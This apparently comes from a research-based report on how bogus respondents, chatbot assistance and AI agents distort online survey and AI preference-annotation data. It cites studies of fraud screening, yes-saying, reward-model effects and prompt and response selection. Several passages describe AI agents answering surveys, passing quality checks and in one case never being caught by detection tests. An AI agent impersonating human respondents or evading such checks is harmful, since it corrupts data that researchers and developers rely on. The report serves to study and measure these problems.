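Some people do this on a much larger scale. Chris Curtis, a market researcher who has worked for YouGov, says in Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* that one person may run large numbers of fake or partly automated accounts to collect payments. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center gives a hypothetical example of someone who makes $30,000 a month by using AI to run five accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey. Cheating on Pew's panel would bring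 in about $22 a month, because members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 per survey.

### Why false answers do not cancel out

If bogus respondents answered at random, they would pull the result of every yes-or-no question towards 50%. In practice they tend to say yes.

For its 2020 study, Pew Research Center collected more than 60,000 interviews from three opt-in survey sources, one crowdsourcing platform, and two panels recruited by post. It counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything they were asked about. By this definition, 4% to 7% of the opt-in and crowdsourced respondents were bogus, compared with 1% in each of the postal panels.

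Of the bogus respondents, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the 2010 health care law (Obamacare), which about half of the public supported at the time. Even after Pew set aside the people who approved of everything, 42% of those who took the survey more than once reported a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, compared with a true figure of about 9% among Americans. Some respondents answered political questions with phrases such as "Great product", apparently thinking they were doing market research. Others, asked what they would like leaders in Washington to get done, pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington.

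When Pew removed the bogus respondents, the share saying the country was heading in the right direction fell by two points in the opt-in panels and four in the crowdsourced sample. Party affiliation and views on new gun laws hardly changed, perhaps because those questions have no obviously positive answer.

Yes-saying does the most damage when the true figure is small. Suppose that 1% of adults regard a chatbot as their closest friend, and 7% of a sample say yes to everything. The survey will find

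0.93 × 1% + 7% = 8%

which is eight times too many. The same 7% would raise a true figure of 50% to only 53.5%.

Careless or fraudulent respondents probably distorted a poll about the Holocaust. In December 2023, YouGov found for The Economist that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and the result received wide news coverage. In January 2024, Pew Research Center put the same question to 5,140 members of its postal panel. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. In the YouGov poll, 48% of young adults also said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

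Assuming Pew's 3% is right, YouGov would have found 20% if about 18% of its young respondents agreed with everything. That is plausible, but the gap on abortion is harder to explain, because about 32% of the young respondents would have to be bogus and all of them choose the restrictive answers. Either there were a great many bogus respondents, or the young people on YouGov's panel also held different views from other young people.

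Sides warns against concluding from this one case that all opt-in polls are wrong, and advises particular caution about findings that depend on a small group's answers to a controversial question. That is fair, but Pew has found the same pattern with an uncontroversial question. In 2022 it asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans do, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of those who said they were not.

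### Young people and minorities

Bogus respondents most distort figures for young and Hispanic adults, because they often claim to belong to these groups. In Pew's 2020 study, 30% of the people flagged as bogus said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. At those rates, in a sample of 1,000 with 50 bogus respondents, 15 of the 100 people who said they were Hispanic would be bogus, compared with 35 of the other 900 (about 4%).

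Weighting would make this slightly worse. Hispanic people made up 16% of adults, so each of the 100 would get a weight of 1.6, and the bogus share of the whole sample would rise from 5% to 5.7%.

Some respondents may make these claims to qualify for surveys, since researchers are often short of young and Hispanic participants. The format of the questions may also make the claims easier. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, and a menu of birth years may start with the most recent, so claiming to be 70 takes more scrolling than claiming to be 20.

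Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) gives more detail on the study in which opt-in samples had an average error of 11.2 points for adults under 30. The error was 7.5 points for people aged 30 to 64 and 2.6 for those 65 and over, nearly as low as in the probability panels. Hardly any of the oldest group answered yes to 10 or more of 16 yes-or-no questions, but 15% of the youngest group and 19% of Hispanic respondents did.

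An opt-in panel could also attract unusual young people. To distinguish this from lying, Pew looked for combinations of answers that are almost never true. Only 0.1% of US adults had received at least three of four government benefits (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment pay and workers' compensation) in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 15% to 18% of respondents who said they were under 30 claimed they had. Such people are too rare to plausibly make up that much of the sample, so false answers are the more likely explanation. Many of those who gave these answers were probably neither young nor Hispanic, so the results don't show that young or Hispanic people are less honest.

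### The church survey that YouGov withdrew

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report called *The Quiet Revival*, based on a YouGov survey of about 13,000 people in England and Wales. The survey found that 12% of people went to church at least once a month in 2024, up from 8% in 2018. Among people aged 18 to 24, the figure had apparently risen from 4% to 16%. If the true figure for that age group was still 4%, one in eight young respondents falsely claiming to go to church would have been enough to produce this result.

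Surveys with random samples showed no such rise. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (January 2026) cites the British Social Attitudes survey, in which churchgoing Christians made up 8% of people aged 18 to 34 in 2018 and 6% in 2024. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, was among the experts who had warned for months that bogus respondents might be to blame for the apparent rise. YouGov at first said that survey design and weighting were the likely reason its polls on churchgoing disagreed, according to Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* (2025).

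In early 2026 YouGov re-examined the data with newer tools. It found fraudulent respondents in some of the groups the survey had emphasised, enough to change the main result by a few points, and admitted that it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly. The Bible Society withdrew the report on 26 March. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026) recounts that the charity had delayed publication by three months while its researchers asked about weighting, sampling error and other possible problems. But the charity had no access to YouGov's fraud detection systems, so it had to accept the company's assurances.

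The survey's quotas made it more vulnerable to fraud. YouGov had set interlocking quotas for age and ethnicity to get a representative sample of young people from each ethnic group. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports the company's explanation that fraudulent respondents have more effect in hard-to-reach groups because fewer genuine respondents are available. Suppose a quota has 100 places and only 80 honest volunteers come forward. The other 20 places stay open until someone else claims to fit, so a quota that makes the sample look more like the census can also attract false answers.

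The Bible Society still believes that more young people are turning to Christianity, and it cites Bible sales and reports from churches. The evidence from random samples is still against this. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 4% of people under 35 in Britain attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, about the same as in earlier years.

YouGov also recruited the national samples for Meta's survey and Anthropic's Public Record. Its failure on the church survey doesn't show that anything was wrong with those samples. YouGov says fewer than 1% of its UK panel members now fail its fraud tests, and Curtis says many other companies would not have bothered with such anti-fraud technology. But matching the samples to the census would not have revealed any fraudulent respondents in them.

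### Three ways of screening

Researchers often try to remove careless participants by looking for people who finish too quickly or who don't choose an answer they were told to choose. Bogus respondents can pass both checks, and those who are after the reward have a good reason to read instructions. In Pew's 2020 study, one question told people to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention. Of the bogus respondents, 84% did so, and 87% passed a speed check.

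Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three other methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents whom Pew surveyed shortly after the November 2024 US presidential election. Everyone completed the survey. For each method, Mercer then recalculated the results without the people it flagged, weighting each version separately.

Mercer's trap questions asked about things that are almost certainly untrue of anyone taking the survey. Of all respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that ceased to exist in 1920. Another 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In total, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

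The second method was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system from CloudResearch. It asks a few questions before the survey begins, including one that needs a written answer, and checks the person's device and location. Nearly half of respondents failed. Of those, 70% had given a poor written answer and 47% had said yes too readily, while only 7% had failed a check for fraudulent behaviour.

Mercer also tried matching respondents to a voter file, a database of nearly all registered voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and 73% of those matched a record, so the method removed 64% of the sample.

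| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| **Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions** | | | | |
| All adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| **Problematic written answers** | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| **Average advantage of being shown first, in points** | | | | |
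| All adults | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Hispanic | 12 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

Matching to the voter file made the data worse because it mostly removed honest people. Among respondents who refused to give their details, only 3% said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Many who refused were presumably protecting their privacy, while some bogus respondents gave a name and address that matched a voter but may not have been their own.

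The other two methods helped, but less than the fall in yes-saying suggests. Trap questions flag people for saying yes to unlikely things, so they were almost bound to remove people who say yes to everything. Order effects are a more independent test. Mercer showed the answers to 13 questions in one order to half of the sample and in reverse to the other half. Honest, attentive people should answer the same way in either order, but answers had an average advantage of seven points when shown first. Trap questions and prescreening roughly halved this advantage.

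Prescreening removed far more people than the trap questions did, but the results were broadly similar, so it probably rejected many honest respondents. Nobody can count them, because there is no sure way to tell who was honest. These mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. The share of people flagged by prescreening was 13 percentage points higher among those who reported no more than a high school education than among college graduates. Some may have lied about their education, but honest people who have difficulty writing could also fail a written test. A developer who screens annotators this way may get better answers from a less representative pool.

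Both methods also flagged self-identified Hispanic respondents more often than White respondents, by 22 points for trap questions and 19 for prescreening. A developer should expect this if bogus respondents often claim to be Hispanic, but a sample can then lose much of a minority group once the bogus answers are removed.

The most surprising result was that every screening method made the election estimate less accurate. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris had 48% each, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, six after prescreening and seven after voter-file matching.

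According to Mercer, the unscreened sample was nearly right because Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the honest respondents and bogus respondents favoured Trump, and these two errors happened to offset each other. People who said yes to at least 10 questions reported voting for Trump by a margin of 30 points, although the candidates were listed in random order. They were probably not Republicans, because similar respondents in Pew's earlier study reported voting for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points. Many may simply name whoever won. A developer who judged the screening by this one result would have kept the bogus respondents.

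### The effect on preference data

An annotator who rates every response highly raises every score. Comparisons offer some protection against this because annotators choose between two responses and can't favor both, but careless choices still affect the results.

Suppose that 60% of honest annotators prefer the warm response to the blunt one, and that 18% of the pool, the share caught by Pew's trap questions, choose at random. The recorded share for the warm response is then

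0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 50% = 58%

and a 60/40 split becomes about 58/42. In a reward model, the gap between the two scores falls from 0.41 to 0.33. The warm response still wins, but the model underestimates how strongly people prefer it.

If the same 18% always choose whichever response they see first, the result depends on the order. The warm response gets 67% when it comes first and 49% when it comes second, so a developer who always showed it second would find a small majority for the blunt one. Randomizing the order for each annotator brings the average back to 58%. This removes the advantage of coming first, but the careless choices still pull the average toward 50%.

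Pew's respondents showed this tendency. When the first answer to a question was that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay in the country legally, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second. Among Hispanic respondents, the figures were 44% and 27%. Across all 13 questions, the first answer had an average advantage of seven points. With an advantage of that size, a fixed order would move the result by about 3.5 points from what a random order gives, which is enough to reverse a 52/48 split.

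Results for a minority can be wrong even when the overall result is sound. Suppose that Hispanic adults prefer the blunt response by 60 to 40, but that 24% of the annotators who say they are Hispanic are bogus, as the submarine question suggests is possible. If they always pick the first response and the warm one comes first, it will get

0.76 × 40% + 24% = 54%

and the developer will report the opposite of what Hispanic adults prefer. If only 2% of the other annotators are bogus, the same behaviour changes their result by two points at most.

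### Supervised annotators

Pew's percentages come from people who take surveys for small rewards, and may overstate carelessness and fraud among supervised annotators. A contractor with regular work has a reason to keep the job, and an employer who checks identity documents can make it hard for one person to hold 50 accounts. But annotators still have incentives to cheat. Those paid by the task earn more if they click faster, and good hourly pay could tempt someone to lie about their age or country.

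None of Pew's studies tested a supervised workforce, and developers have mostly described how they checked the work, not how much of it was careless. OpenAI compared applicants' judgments with its researchers' own, and Meta's vendor had auditors read the annotators' written explanations. An auditor can catch someone who writes nonsense, but cannot check a preference for the warm response in the same way, because there is no right answer to compare it with.

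The level of agreement between annotators also isn't enough to tell whether they answered carefully. Ali and colleagues found modest agreement within demographic groups, which could result from honest differences of opinion or from careless clicking.

Developers can instead hire only people with a good record. On crowdsourcing platforms, researchers often restrict tasks to workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. Pew Research Center accepts that this may help with experiments but considers it dubious for a poll meant to represent Americans of all abilities and levels of education. The same objection applies to annotators, since people who are unusually good at online tasks may not want the same things from a chatbot as everyone else.

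## Answers produced with AI

Even an honest, well-qualified annotator may hand in answers that are not their own. Sometimes a person does the task but consults a chatbot, for example by pasting in the warm and the blunt response and asking which is better. In other cases an AI agent, meaning software that can operate a web browser by itself, completes the whole task. Consulting a chatbot takes a few seconds, while making money from an agent is harder because someone has to set it up and keep its accounts open on a platform that checks identities. Chatbot use is therefore likely to be more common than agent use, and evidence that one is happening does not show that the other is.

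### How a chatbot's choices affect preference data

When a chatbot answers a preference question meant for a person, the dataset may record its choice as that of a 60-year-old woman in Ohio. A reward model trained on the data then learns the chatbot's preferences along with the public's, and the developer uses that reward model to train the next chatbot. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that even modest contamination from AI answers can shift estimates of public opinion, make extreme views look rarer, and eventually feed back into training data.

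If a share a of the answers comes from a chatbot that picks the warm response with probability m, and a share p of the public prefers it, the error is

a × (m − p)

If 56% of the public prefers the warmer of two responses, and 10% of the answers come from a chatbot that always picks it, the developer records 60.4% for warmth, an error of 0.10 × 44 = 4.4 points. The gap between the two responses' scores in the reward model grows from 0.24 to 0.42. Randomizing the order of the responses does not reduce this error, because the chatbot can pick the warmer response wherever it appears.

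The direction of the error depends on the chatbot. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own responses, nine marked their own down, and three showed no clear bias. Preferences that many models share may matter more, since they would bias the data in the same direction even if annotators consulted different chatbots. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models generally prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites earlier work in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

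Chatbots are also poor substitutes for the groups that a balanced sample is supposed to include. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) finds that models' judgments of what is reasonable are slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center had AI models answer survey questions as simulated members of the public. Their answers were a poor guide to public opinion, especially among Republicans and Black adults. The models also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. An annotator who asks a chatbot to answer "as someone like me" may therefore submit a stereotype of their group.

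People who consult a chatbot often follow its advice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers doing a subjective labeling task saw labels suggested by a language model. They did not work faster, but they felt more confident and adopted so many of the suggestions that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models also scored better when tested against these labels. A developer who evaluates a chatbot on AI-assisted preferences could likewise overestimate how much the public likes it.

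AI assistance can be useful when a question has a right answer. The reward-model paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that deliberately combining human annotators with language models worked better than using people alone, particularly on objective tasks such as mathematics and coding. But it also reports strong biases that differed between models. A chatbot might help an annotator check the dose of a medicine, provided the developer discloses the help, but it can't show whether that annotator prefers a warm response.

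Removing AI-produced answers would not completely end the feedback. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that if people's judgments come to depend on AI advice, collecting new human data does not make those judgments independent again. An annotator who has used a warm chatbot for years may sincerely prefer warmth. Their choices would be a valid record of that current preference, even though a chatbot helped form it.

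### How often people consult a chatbot

The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), which examined people's actual conversations with ChatGPT. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35% and relied on what people admitted or on error-prone detection tools.

They first surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada. Of the 504 asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The others took a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing it individually. Participants read lists of statements and reported only how many were true. The statement about using AI appeared in a randomly chosen list, so the difference between the average counts with and without it estimates the share of people who had used AI. The difference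 was about 0.14, which implies about 14%. This was not significantly different from the direct answer, so there was no clear sign that people were hiding their use of AI.

The researchers then studied 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated both their ChatGPT histories and their Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 of them, the worker had messaged ChatGPT during the task. An AI model read these exchanges and classified whether ChatGPT had done any part of the work the worker was supposed to do. One of the researchers checked 100 of the submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

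Workers used ChatGPT on 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total (95% interval 0.7% to 1.3%). The share did not detectably rise over more than three years. As many as 68% of the workers used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%.

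Most assistance was limited to part of a task, and 40% of assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. But 55% included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, and 53% included help with a fixed-format answer, such as a choice or a rating. Choosing between two chatbot responses is both subjective and fixed in format. Prolific's optional AI-assistance detector would not check such a choice because it covers only open-ended answers.

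Cheating also had almost no effect on pay. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the rest. In 60 cases with a payment decision, the instructions visible in the ChatGPT conversation explicitly prohibited AI, and all 60 workers got paid.

The 1.0% figure could be too high or too low. It covers weekly ChatGPT users, who made up about 63% of the workers in a follow-up survey. If nobody else used ChatGPT on studies, the rate for all workers would be about 0.6%. But 76.5% of the 408 workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those conversations. If workers used other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate among the 408 would be about 2%.

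The workers also volunteered their data, and someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT might have been reluctant to do so. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier study completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories. Of those, 425 later shared their Prolific records. They used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't share their records, so heavy users don't seem to have been more reluctant at that stage, but they may still have been less likely to donate their histories in the first place. The study also covers only Prolific, and the researchers could not see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote.

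Higher estimates usually concern particular kinds of task, or count people instead of submissions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI or other outside help from about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in three studies. In an earlier survey cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), 34% of participants on a major platform said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,201 Prolific workers in Germany. Of these, 6% said they used AI to write answers or choose options, and 73% said they did not use it at all.

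Preference tasks may attract more AI use than the average study. Comparing two long responses takes a lot of reading, and Sehgal and colleagues found that participants were more likely to use AI in longer and better-paid tasks. Meta's annotators also had to explain their choices in writing, which a chatbot can do in seconds. An auditor might accept AI-assisted answers, since the participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

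### How often software answers alone

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 13 sources, about 400 from each. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), their detector flagged about 16% of responses from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% from the other 12 sources. A later version of the study puts the Mechanical Turk figure at 11% to 16%.

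Even on Mechanical Turk, the flagged responses probably did not come from modern AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, like those from the simple scripts that people have long used to fill in surveys. When the researchers had AI agents take the survey, the agents did better than humans on nearly every measure. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than AI use of either kind.

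Prolific has a stake in these findings. It funded the study and built the detector, and Gordon and one other researcher work there. David Rothschild, who also worked on the Xbox polls, used to advise the company. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has since cited the study as evidence that the threat is "more hypothetical than empirical".

In Prolific's own test, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But only five agents completed those 125 surveys, 25 each, so the test provides little evidence of how the detector would perform on other kinds of agents. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results because the company has not released the detector.

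In a separate study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first gave their tests to 211 people in person to see how often real humans fail them. They then surveyed people on seven platforms.

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
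| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Mechanical Turk did worst by far in both studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The rates in the table are higher than Gordon and colleagues' partly because people who look up or paste in answers can also fail the tests, so the rates are not estimates of how many respondents were agents. The Prolific rate did not differ significantly from the rate for people tested in person.

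The suspect answers did affect a result. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. But some of those responses may have come from people who use AI on surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it, in which case removing them would leave out a real opinion.

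### The dispute over the threat

In 2025 Westwood showed that an AI agent could give coherent answers to an online survey and pass its quality checks, and called this a potential existential threat to online survey research. Westwood and Samuel Frederick later reported evidence of AI contamination on one platform. Sehgal and colleagues report that Westwood and Frederick projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 points.

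Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses challenges but argue that this work exaggerates them. Completing one survey from a link supplied by a person does not show that an agent can join a panel, build a believable history and take part repeatedly without being caught. Platforms such as Prolific track accounts and devices over time, which makes this much harder. They also argue that the audit overstated AI assistance, because Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having used established methods to reduce it. PNAS, which had published Westwood's work, rejected the reply. Gordon is also a co-author of the reply, so it is not independent of Prolific.

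Each side complains that it can't check the other's work. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld the agent's code and that the audit omitted its questionnaire and sampling method, while Westwood objects that Prolific keeps its detector secret. There is good reason for secrecy, since publishing code or detectors could help people cheat, but it means outsiders must take claims about both the threat and the defence partly on trust. Lin notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against determined attackers.

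The evidence so far supports Westwood's account of what AI can do and, at least on the better platforms, the view of Rothschild's group on how common its use is. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also conclude that AI assistance is not currently an existential threat. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues concede that the signs of bots they had earlier reported on Prolific were not sufficient evidence, but they still show that agents can perform typical online experiments.

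Low rates of AI-produced answers may not last. One agent, whose designer knew Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests in advance, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Annotation can pay much more, with Meta's annotators earning at least $28 an hour, although closer supervision would make an agent harder to hide. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the field was changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead.

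### Large datasets and small groups

If 1% of answers come from a chatbot that always picks warmth, a true figure of 56% appears as 56.4%. That 0.4-point error is within the margin of error for 3,000 independent answers but exceeds it for 300,000. It is still small compared with the 2.9-point error from self-selection in the earlier example. It matters mainly when two models are almost tied, because a response that 49.6% of people prefer could appear to have a narrow majority.

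Small groups are at greater risk because a few people do most of the cheating. Suppose that 1% of annotators let a chatbot make every choice. About 86% of randomly chosen groups of 15 would contain no such person, and their results would be unaffected. In a group that does contain one, the chatbot supplies a fifteenth of the answers. If 48% of the group's other choices favour warmth, the developer will record

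14/15 × 48% + 1/15 × 100% = 51.5%

and report a majority for warmth in a group that narrowly prefers the blunt response.

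## From people to judgments: prompts, options, unstable answers and repeated annotators

A developer could survey a random sample of adults, get an honest answer from every one, and still collect preferences that don't represent the population. The result also depends on which prompts people see, which responses they can choose from, whether they have a settled preference, and how many answers each person gives. Training can then lead the model to give everyone the answer that only a narrow majority preferred.

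### Who chooses the prompts

People may want warmth for some questions and not for others. Suppose that 70% of adults prefer the warm response when the prompt is about a personal problem, but only 40% do when it asks for a fact. If a fifth of the questions people ask chatbots are personal, the warm response should win

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

of comparisons. If half of the prompts in the dataset are personal, it will win 55%. The developer would report a majority for warmth that doesn't exist, and no change to the annotator pool would correct it.

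Neither source of prompts in Meta's Community Alignment dataset was a sample of what people ask. Zhang and colleagues had a Llama model write 1,146 prompts about everyday matters such as travel, writing and careers. They told it to avoid health, politics and several other sensitive subjects, and they favoured the kinds of prompt that had divided people most in their earlier survey. Annotators also wrote prompts, but the instructions, whose wording came from PRISM, asked them to raise something important to them or related to their values, such as religion, family or politics. So the prewritten prompts leave out subjects that many people probably ask about, and the annotators' prompts probably contain more about values than ordinary conversations do.

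In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied why people disagree about which requests to a chatbot are harmful. They had a language model write 62,612 prompts at 11 levels of harm, then used an algorithm to select 150, of which 64% were meant to come from the three middle levels. Each of 100 Prolific workers rated all 150 from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, although education, gender and politics all had detectable effects. The gap is partly due to the design, since the prompts ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. But it means a different selection of prompts could easily change the average rating more than a different selection of people.

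For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 692,919 utterances from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn recurring topics into prompts. Drawing prompts from existing discussions relies less on the researchers' own idea of what Malaysians disagree about. However, people may not ask a chatbot about the things they argue about online, and the researchers were still looking for questions on which cultural background might matter.

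A developer that wants typical prompts could sample them from its chatbot's records, or weight each topic by its share of real use, much as it would weight annotators by age. The resulting prompts would represent what its current users ask, but not what people who avoid chatbots would ask, because those people leave no records.

Judging an answer to one's own question also differs from judging an answer to someone else's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey participants might have used other criteria if they had written the prompts themselves. An annotator who isn't panicking about a presentation may find the blunt response sensible, but want the warm one when they are anxious about their own.

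### Which responses people can choose from

The choice of responses to show people can distort the result. Suppose 56% of a public prefers warm responses and 44% prefers blunt ones. If people are shown only warm responses, the data won't record the 44%'s preference for bluntness. If they are shown two similar warm responses and one blunt one, and those who prefer warmth divide evenly, each warm response gets 28% and the blunt one comes first with 44%.

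Zhang and colleagues examined whether AI models offer people enough choice. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

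In the YouGov survey, people in five countries each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three from responses written by the same model, taking a balanced one and one from each end of a value dimension. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position was the average of their scores.

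People's positions varied widely within every country, though the five countries looked similar. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models and had another model, GPT-4o, compare their answers with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. To measure the overlap, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

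This doesn't mean that the models would disappoint the other 59%, because the calculation leaves out every occasion on which someone picked the default Llama answer. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four options. The researchers had a good reason to exclude these choices, since the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive and so gave people two options of that kind. But Americans chose a model's ordinary answer most of the time, so it is odd to conclude from these data that models fail most Americans.

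Excluding the default answers also leaves little information about each person. American participants saw about 14 prompts each on the two dimensions. If they chose the default 61% of the time on these too, only five or six choices were left to place each person on both dimensions, so some of the spread between people is probably chance. Each model's position was averaged over all the relevant prompts, which would make the models look more alike than the people even if both groups varied equally. So the 41% is rough. The broader finding seems sound, because people were still spread evenly between traditional and secular-rational values when the researchers put the default answers back in.

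A related result matters more for preference data because developers usually produce the options by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. When the researchers ran each model four times per prompt, the four responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, since it changes the wording more than the values. Running the model more times is also inefficient. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent runs will include one about 15% of the time, and reaching 60% would take 23 runs.

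The proposed remedy is to have one model write all four responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This is called negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%.

To see whether this helps with training, they took PRISM's prompts and prepared three sets of responses: four separate answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four diverse answers from one model. GPT-4o played an annotator who always chose the response closest to a given value. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original did. A score of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for the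 smaller Llama model after direct preference optimization:

| Value to be learned | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of two models, four training methods and four values. Using 21 different models helped surprisingly little. PRISM recruited people from 75 countries, but the responses it showed them often gave them no way to show how their values differed.

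GPT-4o, not a human, both chose the preferred responses and judged the trained models, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values, not that traditional people would like the model better. The researchers argue that this hardly affects their negative finding, because a model that can't learn from a perfectly single-minded annotator is unlikely to learn from real ones. They accept that the case for their remedy is weaker, since they tested it on only two dimensions. Community Alignment uses the remedy for three of the four responses at the start of each conversation, where the fourth is a default answer, and for all four after that.

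Offering diverse responses lets more kinds of preference appear in the data. It does not establish how many people hold each preference, because the measured shares still depend on which responses are offered together.

### Whether an answer is a preference

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times, and found that on several issues their earlier and later answers were only weakly related. He concluded that many people had no stable attitude to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Unlike a careless respondent, someone who gives a non-attitude may read the question properly and be trying to help.

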